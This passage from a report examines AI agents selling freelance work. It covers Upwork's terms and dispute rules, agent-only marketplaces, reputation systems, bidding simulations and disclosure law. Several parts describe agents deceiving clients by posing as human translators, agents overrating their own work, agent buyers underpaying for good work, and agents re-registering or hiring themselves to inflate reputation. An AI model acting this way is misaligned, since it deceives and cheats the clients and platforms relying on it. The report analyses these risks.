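"Agents" in that clause probably means employees and representatives, since software is not legally an agent. The distinction makes little difference, because a program acting through the operator's account is part of the operator's own use of the site. Other companies mention AI agents explicitly. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from the delivery company Instacart that refers to "AI Agents you enable".

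### Whether the summer terms still apply

The quoted clauses may be inaccurate. By the autumn, ConductAtlas had withdrawn all the clauses of Upwork's Terms of Service that it had published, and it reported that the quoted wording of 11 of them appeared in none of its saved copies. It isn't clear whether the $10 cap was one of the 11.

ConductAtlas may have misfiled the text rather than invented it. It recorded the same 115 new sentences under both the Terms of Service and the Privacy Policy, although the terms for the test are a separate document. The general clauses are also common. By the tracker's count, 292 of 352 platforms limit their liability in a similar way and 233 require an indemnity. The $10 figure is more unusual and comes from a single quotation, so it is the least certain of Upwork's limits.

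It is also unclear whether these terms cover users after the August launch, because Upwork wrote them for invited testers. A second version on July 7 mostly added section numbers and still barred agents from autonomous hiring, autonomous matching and moving money. According to ConductAtlas, the terms apply to a tester until that person accepts replacement terms. ConductAtlas's last saved copy of the Terms of Service, from October 21, was still dated July 20, and the tracker had detected no later change.

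There is no sign that Upwork has replaced the terms, so they probably still bind the people who accepted them in the summer. Someone who first connected an agent in September may not have accepted the same text, including the $10 cap, because Upwork could show different terms when a user connects. The approval steps are more certain, since Upwork's help page still described them in late November. The general cap, the exclusion and the indemnity don't depend on the test.

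The uncertainty changes little for a dissatisfied client, because Upwork owes almost nothing under either set of terms. The client has to get the money from the seller, and the practical way to do that is through Upwork's dispute process.

### A disputed translation

Suppose the operator's agent submits the English manual, and on the tenth day the heater company notices that the curtain distance is wrong. The company refuses to release the $400 and asks for its money back, and the operator opens a dispute.

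Upwork's *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute* gives the client five calendar days to respond. If the client misses the deadline, Upwork pays the freelancer. A client who declines to pay must describe the agreement, explain how the work fell short and attach any documents, and can't edit the submission afterwards. The mistake in this manual is easy to show with two screenshots, but it would be harder to make the case against a merely clumsy translation, especially for a company that hired a translator because nobody there reads German.

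To win a dispute, the client has to show that the work doesn't match what the two sides agreed. Who or what did the work matters only if the contract ruled out AI or the seller lied about it. Otherwise, a seller who delivers a good translation should win even if an agent produced it.

Upwork's staff then review both accounts and propose a result, typically within two days. Each side has two days to accept. If both do, Upwork moves the money accordingly. If either rejects the proposal or doesn't respond, Upwork issues a notice of non-resolution, and both sides have seven days to agree to arbitration and pay for it.

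An outside company called Brief supplies the arbitrator, whose decision is final. Upwork contributes to the cost only on contracts worth more than $20,000. Otherwise the two sides normally split it, and GigRadar, whose blog advises agencies that sell through Upwork, puts the price at $337.50 each. What happens next depends on who pays:

- If both pay, the arbitrator decides who gets the escrow.
- If only one pays, that side gets it.
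- If neither pays, it goes back to the client.

On a $400 job, these rules favor whoever is more willing to spend $337.50 on arbitration. If the operator pays and the heater company doesn't, the operator collects the $400 and, after the arbitration fee, keeps $62.50 if Upwork charges the operator nothing or $2.50 if it charges 15%. Once the operator has paid, the heater company must spend $337.50 for a chance to recover $400. Assuming the winner doesn't get the arbitration fee back, paying makes sense only if the company is more than 84% sure of winning (337.50 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.84).

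Disputes over smaller jobs favor the client. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, and paying $337.50 to arbitrate over that amount makes no financial sense. A client who rejects the work in time, answers the dispute and then declines arbitration will normally get the money back. This protects clients against operators who submit bad work in bulk, but it also lets a dishonest client refuse a good translation, whether a person or an agent made it, and probably get away with it.

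The company is much worse off if it notices the mistake on day 30. Upwork has released the money by then, and its terms forbid clients from asking their bank to reverse a charge. The company can still ask the operator for a refund, but the operator may refuse. Upwork then offers mediation, followed by arbitration, but with no money in escrow, the operator no longer loses money by not responding. If the operator won't take part, the company can get a binding decision by paying the whole arbitration fee, which at GigRadar's price would mean spending $675 to recover $400. An operator who ignores the decision faces suspension from Upwork, which is a weak threat if the account is new or the operator has already withdrawn the money.

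ConductAtlas reports that since July, Upwork's terms have also made bonus payments non-refundable and excluded them from dispute assistance. Hourly contracts follow a different timetable because there is no deliverable to approve. According to the Upwork help text *Request a refund from the freelancer or agency*, clients can file a dispute from Monday to Friday after each billing week. They have up to 365 days to request a refund, but again the freelancer has to agree to it.

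The escrow process decides only who gets the money the client paid in. It can't make the operator pay for a second translator or for reprinting 5,000 manuals, and it can't compensate the burned customer. Even if the heater company wins the dispute outright, it gets back $400 and still has no usable manual. To recover more, it would have to sue the operator for breach of contract, which would help only if it could find the operator and the operator had money.

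### One person behind each account

The case for Upwork's approach is that someone is always responsible. Every connected agent works through an authenticated account, so an angry client is dealing with a person or firm that has a name, a payment history and something to lose. Users answer for an agent's actions as if they were their own, so Upwork can suspend an account without first working out whether a bad message came from the model, the prompt or a person.

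The operator is also usually the right person to hold responsible, because the operator picks the agent and the jobs, writes the instructions and sees the work before the client does. Upwork advertises more than 10,000 skills and could not check German translations, bathroom models and code equally well. If it had to guarantee all of it, Upwork would probably raise its fees or shut agents out, and some operators would go back to uploading the files by hand without telling anyone.

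But the operator may be unable to pay. The terms make operators liable for everything, including Upwork's legal costs, but that doesn't help a client with a large loss if the operator lives on another continent and has few assets. Upwork has the money and can see every account's record, but it has limited its own liability to almost nothing.

Upwork earns money from bids as well as from its share of each contract. It sells Connects, the credits that freelancers spend on bids, and bidding on a typical job takes between 6 and 16 of them, by Dubey's account. The $19.99 monthly plan includes 100, so a bid costs between about $1.20 and $3.20 if the whole subscription is counted as the price of the credits. Upwork normally keeps that money even if the bidder loses. An agent that helps a freelancer send 50 bids a month instead of 10 therefore brings Upwork more revenue before it has done any contract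 work. If all 50 bids are for the same few jobs that people were already bidding on, most of that money is spent on losing bids.

Upwork has a reason to care about quality, since clients who keep receiving bad work will leave. As one precaution, Claude recommends only freelancers with a Job Success Score of at least 90%, although Upwork says it has not individually vetted or endorsed them. But when a client leaves, Upwork loses only that client's future fees, while the client may have lost far more on a single job, especially if the work was a safety manual rather than a logo.

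Upwork could narrow this gap without guaranteeing every file. It could extend the label to finished work and require a named person to confirm that they had checked any deliverable where a mistake might injure someone. It could also hold payment longer when an agent submits the work. Honest freelancers would wait longer for their pay, but a client who needs a German speaker would have more than 14 days to find one.

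## Marketplaces built for agents: who is the seller?

On Upwork an agent works through a person's account, so that person is the seller. Some newer marketplaces list the agent itself, under its own name and often with its own rating and wallet. The client then knows that software will do the work, but may not know who runs it, which the client needs to know if the work is bad.

Four marketplaces built for agents opened within about seven weeks in early 2026. NEAR AI, which builds AI services around the NEAR cryptocurrency, launched its Agent Market in early February, according to The Cryptonomist's *NEAR AI agents power new decentralized marketplace for autonomous economic transactions* (2026). ClawGig, where people post small jobs and only agents bid, opened within days of it. On dealwork.ai, which opened on March 8, humans and agents compete for the same jobs, and either can be the client.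 The software company monday.com launched Agentalent.ai on March 23 for businesses that want an agent in a lasting role. Prices there start at around $2,000 a month, according to Constellation Research's *Monday launches AI agent marketplace* (2026).

### Many agents, few clients

Very little money has gone through these sites, and nearly all the figures come from the sites or their users. In *Numbers Never Lie*, the AI agent PomeloLobster counted 147 contracts completed on dealwork.ai by March 10, worth $87 in total, or about $0.59 each. Some details in its analysis are odd. It describes human jobs that took seven days on a market that was two days old. It also puts writing at 38.5% of jobs, which matches five of the 13 listings then open but doesn't match any whole number of the 147 contracts.

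JETTO's launch post for the site, *Welcome to dealwork.ai*, gives the example of an agent writing a piece of software for $80, which is nearly as much as the site had paid out in total. By late May, dealwork.ai had 769 accounts but had gone more than 40 days without a new contract. Those figures come from *100 Cycles In* by Nimbus, the AI agent that runs much of the site. Nimbus called the lack of demand "still unsolved".

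In *I Built a Freelance Marketplace Where AI Agents Are the Freelancers* (2026), ClawGig's founder reported 14 jobs posted and two completed on the first day, at typical prices of $3 to $12. Agentalent.ai opened with 17 agents. NEAR's market looks busier, but the figures come from *Write blog post*, a job listing there in which growth_hacker ordered an article presenting the market as a success story. growth_hacker claimed 494 agents, 2,000 jobs and 12,000 NEAR in payments, or about 6 NEAR per job.

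Judging by their published numbers, none of these sites has handled enough jobs to show how well its safeguards work when one goes badly wrong. Any of them may have grown since those numbers were published.

### From registration to payment on NEAR's market

NEAR AI's *Agent Market Skill*, a file of instructions for agents, describes each step of a job. To register, an agent sends a name and optional skill tags, and receives a NEAR account and a key for later requests. No person has to approve the registration or show identification. The agent can name an owner, but that field takes another agent's ID.

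Suppose the heater company brings its German safety manual to this market. The company, or an agent acting for it, needs at least 1 NEAR in its wallet and sets a budget and a deadline of one hour to seven days. Agents bid by sending a price, a delivery time and a proposal that only the client can read. When the client picks a bid, the market moves the bid price from the client's wallet into escrow. A client in a hurry can instead have the market assign an agent from the right category.

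The blog post job drew 12 bids, from 7 to 18 NEAR. The client chose budget_skynet, an agent with no star rating that asked for 15 NEAR and promised delivery in an hour. The losing bidders included a five-star agent at 17 NEAR, a four-star agent at 14, and a three-star agent that offered the same one-hour delivery for 10. This is only one job, and budget_skynet may have written the best proposal.

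The chosen agent submits a link or up to 50,000 characters of text. If it submits nothing within 24 hours after its own estimated delivery time, the market cancels the assignment. The client can ask for changes, open a dispute, or accept the work, which releases the escrow. An agent can take all these steps for the client through an MCP server. One agent could therefore order and pay for the translation, and another could write it, without a person reading the manual in either language.

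NEAR AI's launch post describes a "dispute agent" that considers all sides of a dispute, can ask for more information and then rules. The company expects agents to replace legal contracts and courts. That looks premature, given how much bad work the Center for AI Safety's automated judge approved. But a dispute agent has the advantage of reading the client's complaint, so it could check the curtain distance if the heater company pointed it out. Agoragentic, a smaller agent market, is more cautious. Its *Marketplace Terms* allow an AI model to review the evidence in a dispute, but the model's recommendation can't move any money.

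Before an agent can bid on a job that pays in dollars, its human operator must pass an identity check with the payment company Stripe. Jobs that pay in the cryptocurrency NEAR, or in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, don't require this check. A client who might want to sue is therefore better off offering dollars, although getting the operator's name from Stripe could take a court order.

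### When the client says nothing

If the client on NEAR's market ignores a delivery for 24 hours, the system opens a dispute and the money stays in escrow. Dealwork.ai instead releases the payment if the client doesn't respond.

JETTO's launch post promises that the money "only moves when both sides agree". According to a later post on the site, *What Happens When an Escrow Contract Expires* (2026), each contract has a review window of 24 hours to seven days. If the client neither approves nor disputes the work in that time, the site pays the agent. If there is a dispute, the money stays in escrow until someone resolves the dispute manually.

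Clients used to have even less protection. *Per-Contract Auto-Release Windows* explains that the site once released payment as soon as a contract reached its "completed" state, leaving the client "zero seconds" to verify the work. An agent could return code that failed every test and collect the money before anyone ran one. The new windows fix that, but the two posts differ on whether the window starts at delivery or when the contract is marked completed, which could matter to a client with only 24 hours.

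The windows mainly suit clients that check work automatically. A software team can run its tests overnight and have a program open a dispute if they fail. PomeloLobster recommends acceptance checks such as a word-count script, which can complete a contract in milliseconds. Such a script could confirm that the heater manual has the right word count and all its headings, but it would also pass a translation that puts the curtain 10 centimetres from the heater.

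Abbababa, another market for agents, allows five minutes by default for filing a dispute, compared with Upwork's 14 days, according to Abbababa's *Dispute Resolution Policy*. IETF's *PACT* (2026), a draft proposal and not an adopted standard, would remove the time limit and release escrow only when the work has reached an agreed level of assurance.

Escrow software can also fail sellers. Nimbus found that a bug had kept payment from reaching the workers on 37 completed dealwork.ai contracts. The site now checks for unpaid completed contracts every 15 minutes, as Nimbus explained in *Escrow release is now fully automatic*.

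### Who stands behind the agent

Agentalent.ai requires the most of its sellers. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require each agent to have an "identifiable human operator" who takes legal and operational responsibility for it. The agent's owner is accountable for what the agent does while working for a client, and the client must name one of its own people as accountable for each job posting. Agents also go through authentication and qualification before clients see them, according to the company's announcement, *monday.com Launches Agentalent.ai, a Hiring Platform for Enterprise AI Agents*.

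The site isn't a party to the contract between client and owner, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent it has verified will perform. It excludes indirect losses and limits its liability to what the claimant paid it in the previous 12 months, so a client who has paid the site nothing could recover nothing from it. Users must indemnify the site against claims that arise from their use of it. These terms resemble Upwork's, but a client spending $2,000 a month has good reason to negotiate a proper contract with the owner, including who pays for bad work. The site's terms don't require the owner to have insurance or enough money to pay a claim.

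| Marketplace | Seller | Person behind the agent | Defective work | After payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR Agent Market | The registered agent | Identity check only for dollar jobs | Client can refuse or dispute it before accepting | Agent can withdraw to an outside crypto wallet |
| dealwork.ai | The agent's or human's account | A user authorizes the agent in a browser | Client must dispute it before the window closes | Money is in the agent's wallet |
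| ClawGig | The agent | No identity check for the agent | Client can withhold approval | Crypto payment, no chargebacks |
| Agentalent.ai | The agent's owner | Identifiable operator required | Owner is responsible; details depend on the contract | Depends on the contract |

On the first three sites, a client may know the seller only by the name in the table. The contract is probably with whoever deployed the agent, but the client would have to find that person first, and few would try over a $3 job.

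Payment in cryptocurrency makes this harder. ClawGig pays agents in USDC on the Solana blockchain. Its founder lists "no chargebacks" among the advantages, and points out that an agent can hold a Solana wallet but can't open a bank account. This is convenient for the seller, but it means that no bank can reverse the client's payment and none has checked who received it.

When it launched, ClawGig kept its escrow in an ordinary database, so the company could presumably correct a mistake before the agent withdrew the money. The founder planned to move the escrow to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that pays out by fixed rules. Claw Earn, an unrelated market, already uses one. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Agent API Reference* says that any funded wallet can take part, and that the escrow has no emergency withdrawal and no way for an administrator to pause it. The operator therefore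 can't take the money, but it also can't step in to help a client. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* say the company doesn't guarantee or mediate transactions between users.

Circle, which issues USDC, describes one way to refund a client after the seller has withdrawn the money. The arbiter pays the client out of its own funds and records a debt, which the seller repays from future earnings. If the seller abandons their wallet, the arbiter bears the loss, so few arbiters are likely to offer this for sellers they can't identify.

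### Bids from agents that misjudge themselves

Competitive bidding is supposed to help the client find a seller who can do the job cheaply. A seller who fails less often wastes less money and can charge less, but bidding works this way only if sellers know how often they fail.

Suppose each attempt at a job costs $60 in computing and the client pays only for usable work. To break even, an agent has to charge its cost divided by its chance of success. One agent succeeds 60% of the time and estimates that rate correctly, so it charges at least $100. A second succeeds 30% of the time but estimates its rate at 90%, so it calculates that $67 is enough when it needs $200. A client that takes the lower bid halves its chance of getting usable work. When a dozen agents bid, the lowest price may come from the most overconfident one.

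Reputation should correct this in time, as the second agent's failures lower its rating. But the rating drops only after the agent has failed a client and the client has noticed. Overconfidence also seems common among agents, since the Center for AI Safety found that they overrate their own work.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance market called AI-Work to study agents as bidders. In each round, an agent either bids on jobs or gives up the round to train a skill. It never sees its own skill level directly. The market ranks bids by combining the agent's reputation for that type of task with its price, and gives reputation somewhat more weight:

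score ∝ reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ bid)^0.4

Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15.0%, by bidding low, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2%, despite an average reputation of only 2.80 stars out of five. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best reputation, 3.36 stars, but won just 10.9%. A low price could therefore make up for a mediocre reputation, even under a formula that favored reputation. These models are well behind the best of late 2026. In the main experiments, the simulation also generated the quality of the work from each agent's hidden skill level, so the results concern only bidding.

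Chiu and colleagues also wrote a prompt that made agents consider their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans. Agents that used it won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. The result doesn't show how much self-assessment contributed, because the prompt covered all three subjects, but agents whose reasoning included self-assessment also tended to earn more. An operator therefore has some commercial reason to want an agent that can assess its own skills.

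In Chiu and colleagues' study, agents undercut one another and trained less when they could see the previous round's winning prices. They trained more, and clients got better value, when pay depended on quality. NEAR's listing for the blog post is closer to the first setup because it shows the price of every bid, at least after the job has ended. If a fixed payment is released after 24 hours without a response, the agent is rewarded for quality only through its reputation.

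One agent can also do many jobs at once, so a few agents with good reputations can take most of the work. AI-Work's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, reached 0.70 with a single type of task but fell to 0.24 with 64 types. If one agent dominated a translation market, a flaw in it could spoil hundreds of manuals before its rating fell.

### When the client is an agent too

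An agent acting as the client can misjudge the work or underpay for it. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) tested a market in which every agent both buys and sells. They built 25 agents from five small models and five kinds of skills, and drew on 234 tasks such as editing documents and querying data. Sellers submitted sealed bids, and the buyer chose among them by price, proposal and reputation. The buyer later inspected the work without knowing how the benchmark would score it.

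The contract guarantees the seller half the winning bid, and the buyer decides how much of the rest to pay. On a $400 job, a buyer could pay $200 for a perfect translation. Liu and colleagues count anything below 95% of the bid, or $380 here, as underpayment, and they separately count underpayment for objectively good work. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

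The agents completed useful work and gained from trading, but they kept disagreeing over payment. A buyer keeps whatever it doesn't pay, so it has a reason to underpay, though it may also fail to recognize good work. Some agents became mainly buyers and others mainly sellers, and some pairs traded in both directions. Changing a single rule sometimes had side effects elsewhere in the market, which is a reason to test such rules before real money depends on them.

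Guaranteed half-payment protects sellers from buyers like these, but makes other buyers pay for useless work. The heater company would owe $200 for a manual it had to throw away. Full escrow with a right to refuse protects the buyer instead, but leaves an honest seller waiting on a dispute. Neither rule works well if the agent inspecting the translation can't tell whether it is good.

### An honest label and a disposable name

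The best argument for open agent markets is that they remove one kind of deception, in which agents pose as people. Clients on ClawGig can't mistake the seller for a human translator, so they can write the brief with software in mind, offer a lower price and plan their own checks. ClawGig's founder mostly advertises speed and cost, with proposals arriving in about 60 seconds, but the format also gives an agent's operator no reason to disguise the agent. JETTO makes a related case for dealwork.ai, where agents and humans compete openly and the client picks whichever suits the job.

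That works less well where a client can reserve jobs for humans, as on dealwork.ai. PomeloLobster found that design jobs, which had the highest budgets and took longest to fill, were often reserved for humans. An operator who wants that work has a reason to register as a human and have an agent do it.

Even when an agent is honestly labeled, the client learns only that an agent is doing the work. One agent that introduced itself on dealwork.ai's *Blog* gave just a first name for its "human owner/operator, Ruslan", which is still more than clients learn about most agents.

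Sites therefore rely heavily on reputation. dealwork.ai publishes a score between 0 and 1 for each agent, along with its completion rate, dispute rate and number of contracts. *Public Pact Scores* (2026), the post that announced the score, explains that a new agent gets no score rather than a misleading default. *Agent Reputation Without Ratings* argues for contract data over stars because an agent hiring other agents needs a figure it can read without a human having rated each job. But a client who never opens the file raises no dispute, and the site pays the agent when the window closes. The score seems to count that contract as a success, in which case unchecked work improves an agent's reputation just as checked work does.

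A bad reputation is also easy to escape. AI-Work's formulas show roughly how much an agent could gain by changing its name. A new agent starts with the market's average reputation, say 0.6 out of 1. After each job, the simulation adds the quality of the work to the agent's record and reduces the weight of everything before it. With one simulation's settings (a 15% discount per update and a small weight on the starting value), an agent whose work averages 0.2 ends up with a reputation of about 0.25. If it registers again under a new name, it returns to 0.6. Under its old name, it would have to bid about $109 to match a newcomer's $400 bid.

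Registering a new name on NEAR's market takes one request and no identification. ClawGig agents also register with a single call to the site's software, according to Product Hunt's *ClawGig*. Upwork accounts are harder to replace because they are tied to legal names.

An operator could buy a good record. Jobs on dealwork.ai can cost as little as $0.01, and the site charges 3% when one agent hires another. *Public Pact Scores* gives an example of a score of 0.91 based on 44 contracts. Someone with two agents could have one hire the other 44 times at that price and pay less than two cents in fees, unless the site rounds them up or detects that the same person controls both agents. Deposits or identifiers linked to a person would make it harder to start again with a new agent. Agentalent.ai's verification should already do some of this, because an owner whose agent fails has to bring the next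 one to a site that has their identity on file.

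## What the client and the platform must be told: seller rules, disclosure law and Amazon v. Perplexity

Clients on an ordinary freelance site often have to ask whether software will do the work, whereas clients on an agent marketplace already know it will. Upwork labels the messages a connected agent writes but not the finished file, and Fiverr leaves it to the client to raise the subject.

### Rules that depend on the client asking

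Fiverr's AI guidelines allow freelancers to use AI tools and hold them fully accountable for what they deliver. The work has to be original and "meaningfully refined and customized" for the client, so an agent's raw output doesn't meet that standard. Fiverr also tells clients that freelancers don't necessarily disclose every tool they use. A client who wants no AI is supposed to say so before placing the order or immediately afterwards. The freelancer then has to honor the request and explain how they will do the job.

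A heater company that first asks whether AI was used on the day the translation is delivered has asked too late. It can still complain that the translation is unrefined AI output, but it would have to show that nobody refined it. Most of the evidence for that is on the operator's computer.

Fiverr's *Community Standards* also prohibit misrepresentation, which Fiverr defines broadly enough to include innocent misstatements and "an incomplete statement of a material fact". A seller who advertises "every line translated by me" and has an agent do it has clearly broken this rule. A seller who advertises only "German to English translation" probably hasn't, since Fiverr's guidelines treat AI use as something clients should ask about. The standards also forbid using your own details to create a profile for anyone else. Fiverr presumably wrote this rule for people who lend their identity to other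 people, but it could also apply to an operator who opened an account just for an agent to run.

Freelancer.com's *User Agreement* defines a user as "an individual who visits or uses the Website, including via the API". If a program bids through the API, the individual is still the user. This definition helps identify who answers for the bid, but the client can't tell from it that a program wrote the bid.

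Etsy, which mostly sells goods, went further in 2024. According to Entrepreneur, it began requiring a tag on each listing, such as "Made by a seller" or "Designed by a seller", and allowed AI-generated art as long as sellers were transparent about it. Buyers can therefore learn before paying how an item was made. This is easier for a print that already exists than for a translation, where the seller would have to promise in advance how they will work.

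Software can also make nondisclosure the default. ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for AI agents, lists one for selling on Fiverr. Its instructions recommend mentioning AI in the seller's listing but don't require it. They call for a truthful answer if the client asks, and otherwise require no disclosure. This roughly matches Fiverr's guidelines, but ClawHub's review of the add-on warns that a user who relied on the instructions could disclose too little under some contracts or local laws.

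Fiverr may also struggle to enforce its existing rules. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* examined 593 listings for AI-enabled sexual content on the site and found that 87.6% violated its policies on pornography and deepfakes. The researchers chose a category where violations were likely, so the figure is weak evidence about Fiverr as a whole. But those violations were in public listings, and a seller who forwards an agent's translation without disclosing it is much harder to catch.

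### Why sellers keep quiet

Sellers have good reason to expect that disclosing AI use will lose them work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which participants read about people doing ordinary professional tasks. Participants who were told that the person had disclosed using AI consistently trusted that person less. Clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by about a fifth.

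Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory removed the penalty. Participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate still penalized disclosure, but less. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from how the work ought to be done.

Participants lost even more trust when a third party exposed the AI use. An honest policy therefore pays only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that disclosure costs a seller 20% of a client's trust and exposure costs 30%. (The second figure is only an illustration.) Silence is then the better bet as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds:

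0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67

Few operators who read their agent's work before sending it would put their chance of being caught that high.

*Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University, reports a similar penalty across four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. But the penalty depended on who was judging. In a simulated hiring decision, managers who never used AI were less likely to pick a candidate who did, while managers who were frequent users preferred such a candidate.

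Both sets of experiments measured reactions to short descriptions, mostly of strangers. A client who has received five good translations from a seller might react differently to learning that an agent helped. Upwork's chief executive says clients increasingly assume that freelancers use AI, though they may not assume that an agent does the whole job.

### Is the quality of the work enough?

A seller might reply that the client ordered a translation and received a good one. Translators don't disclose which dictionaries they use, and Upwork's dispute process is mainly about whether the work matches the agreement. If clients rate good work lower once they learn AI was used, mandatory disclosure will make them reject some sellers whose work would have satisfied them.

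That argument is convincing when the client can test the result, as with a script that renames files. It is weaker for the heater manual, because the company can't read German and relies on the seller's experience as evidence that the curtain distance is right. If an agent did the translation and the seller didn't check it, the seller's experience doesn't show that the distance is right, and the company would want to know that before printing 5,000 copies.

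Even when the work is good, the agent may have exposed the client's confidential information. The manual may describe a heater that isn't on sale yet. An agent typically sends the text to its developer's servers and may pass parts of it to other services. Whether anyone keeps the text or trains a model on it depends on the operator's settings and contracts, which the client never sees. If the heater company has promised a retailer to keep the design secret, the operator may have caused the company to break that promise. Human freelancers also store files with outside companies, so a confidentiality clause should cover more than AI, but agents make the problem more common.

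Copyright matters more for a logo or a program. American copyright law protects only work with a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing prompts is generally not enough to make someone the author of what a model produces. If an agent designs a mascot from the client's brief and no human reworks it, the operator may have no copyright to transfer, and a competitor could copy the mascot freely. A client who buys a logo is somewhat better off, because trademark law can protect a logo used in trade regardless of who or what drew it.

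Fiverr's *Community Standards* require freelancers to have all the necessary rights to what they create, including copyright. An operator who sells an unedited AI-generated mascot as the client's exclusive property may be promising exclusive rights that don't exist.

Price is a weaker reason for disclosure. A fixed price pays for a result, and an operator has no more duty to discount fast work than a human translator does, even though a client who offered $400 for what looked like a day of skilled work might have offered $100 for ten minutes of computing and a quick check. But on an hourly contract, an operator who bills eight hours for a job that took an agent ten minutes has lied about the time, even if the translation is good.

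A client would learn little of this from a statement that the seller "used AI", which could mean anything from running a spell-checker to delegating the whole job. The heater company would learn more by asking who will check the English against the German and where its files will go. For a mascot, it should also ask how much of the drawing a person will do. It can put these questions in the job post, before any seller has a reason to avoid them.

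### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets disclosure rules that began to apply on August 2, 2026. They divide duties between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it professionally. On a freelance site, the provider is usually the developer and the deployer is the operator. An operator who builds an agent and runs it under their own name could be both. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used there, so it can apply to a translator in Ohio who uses an agent to work for a client in Hamburg.

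The table applies each duty to an agent that negotiates with a client and to a logo or program that the operator delivers privately.

| Duty | Who owes it | Negotiating agent | Private logo or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Yes, unless it is obvious | No |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | Probably, for text the agent generates | Yes for the logo, unclear for code |
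| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | Only if the agent does this, for example on a video call | No |
| Label deepfakes and some published text | Deployer | Only if it imitates something real, such as a person's voice | Normally no |

All four duties apply from August 2. Under the one exception in the 2026 amendments, providers whose content generators were already on the market by that date had until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

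The first duty fits the negotiating agent well. If the heater company's buyer is discussing price and delivery with an agent, the agent must be designed so that the buyer clearly learns it is an AI no later than the first exchange. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but it isn't obvious on a site where the seller's profile shows a human translator.

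The disclosure duty covers only systems that "interact directly" with a person. On Upwork, an agent drafts a message and the operator approves it, so the agent's developer could argue that the buyer is dealing with a human who uses a writing tool. That seems right if the operator reads and edits the messages, but less so if the operator approves 40 of them in a minute. The duty also gives no protection when the buyer's own agent handles the conversation, because the seller's agent is then not interacting with a person.

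Article 50 gives the client much less information about the finished work. The image generator's provider has to mark the logo, but only in a form that software can read. A client who never runs a detector won't see the mark, and it may not survive if the operator redraws the logo in another program. The operator doesn't need to add a visible label, because the logo is not a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A video in which the client's chief executive seems to recommend a heater would need a label.

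The marking duty covers text as well as pictures and sound, but it is arguable whether computer code counts as text. It is also unclear whether the duty covers the translation, because Article 50 exempts systems that don't substantially change the input or its meaning, and a good translation changes the words but keeps the meaning.

The labeling rule for text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Delivering text privately to a client isn't publishing it, but the client may publish it later. If an undisclosed agent writes an article about vaccine safety for a clinic's website, the operator used the AI but the clinic publishes the text. The clinic can't label the article as AI-written if it doesn't know that it is, and it isn't clear that the duty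 to label falls on the clinic.

Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. The fine goes to the authorities, so a client who wants its $400 back still has to rely on the contract.

### American rules on bots and deception

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, covers a narrower kind of deception. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

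An agent might bid on the heater manual with the line "I grew up in Munich and have translated safety manuals for 12 years." This would probably break the law, because it presents the software as an invented person to win a sale. An agent that writes only "I can deliver by Friday" is a harder case, since a prosecutor would have to prove an intent to mislead.

The law also defines a bot as an automated account where a person is behind none, or almost none, of the actions. An account may not qualify if its operator approves each message or does half the jobs herself. The law covers only sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States. The agent marketplaces described earlier almost certainly have fewer, and some large freelance sites may too.

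The bot law doesn't help with the privately delivered logo or program either. The sale has usually happened before the operator hands over the file, and the law covers communications that bring about sales, not how a product was made.

The Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, is broader. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has followed since 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. A designer who sells "hand-drawn" logos made by an agent has probably broken this rule. Saying nothing about AI is not automatically deceptive, but a profile that stresses the seller's 12 years of experience can create a false impression when the seller no longer does the work.

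The trust experiments are some evidence that such an omission is material. If clients trust a designer a fifth less after hearing about AI, the information probably affects whom they hire. That loss of trust is also the seller's commercial reason for staying silent.

The FTC is unlikely to pursue one translator over $400, and a client can't sue under the FTC Act. Clients can instead sue under state consumer laws or for misrepresentation, though some of those state laws protect only consumers, not a company buying a manual. Utah's 2024 AI law, which is close to Fiverr's approach, requires a business in consumer sales to disclose that the customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks.

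### Amazon v. Perplexity

Telling the client about an agent doesn't settle whether the platform has to accept it. Upwork allows agents only through its own connection, but an operator might argue that they can let any software use their own account. The leading American case on that argument, Amazon v. Perplexity, is about shopping.

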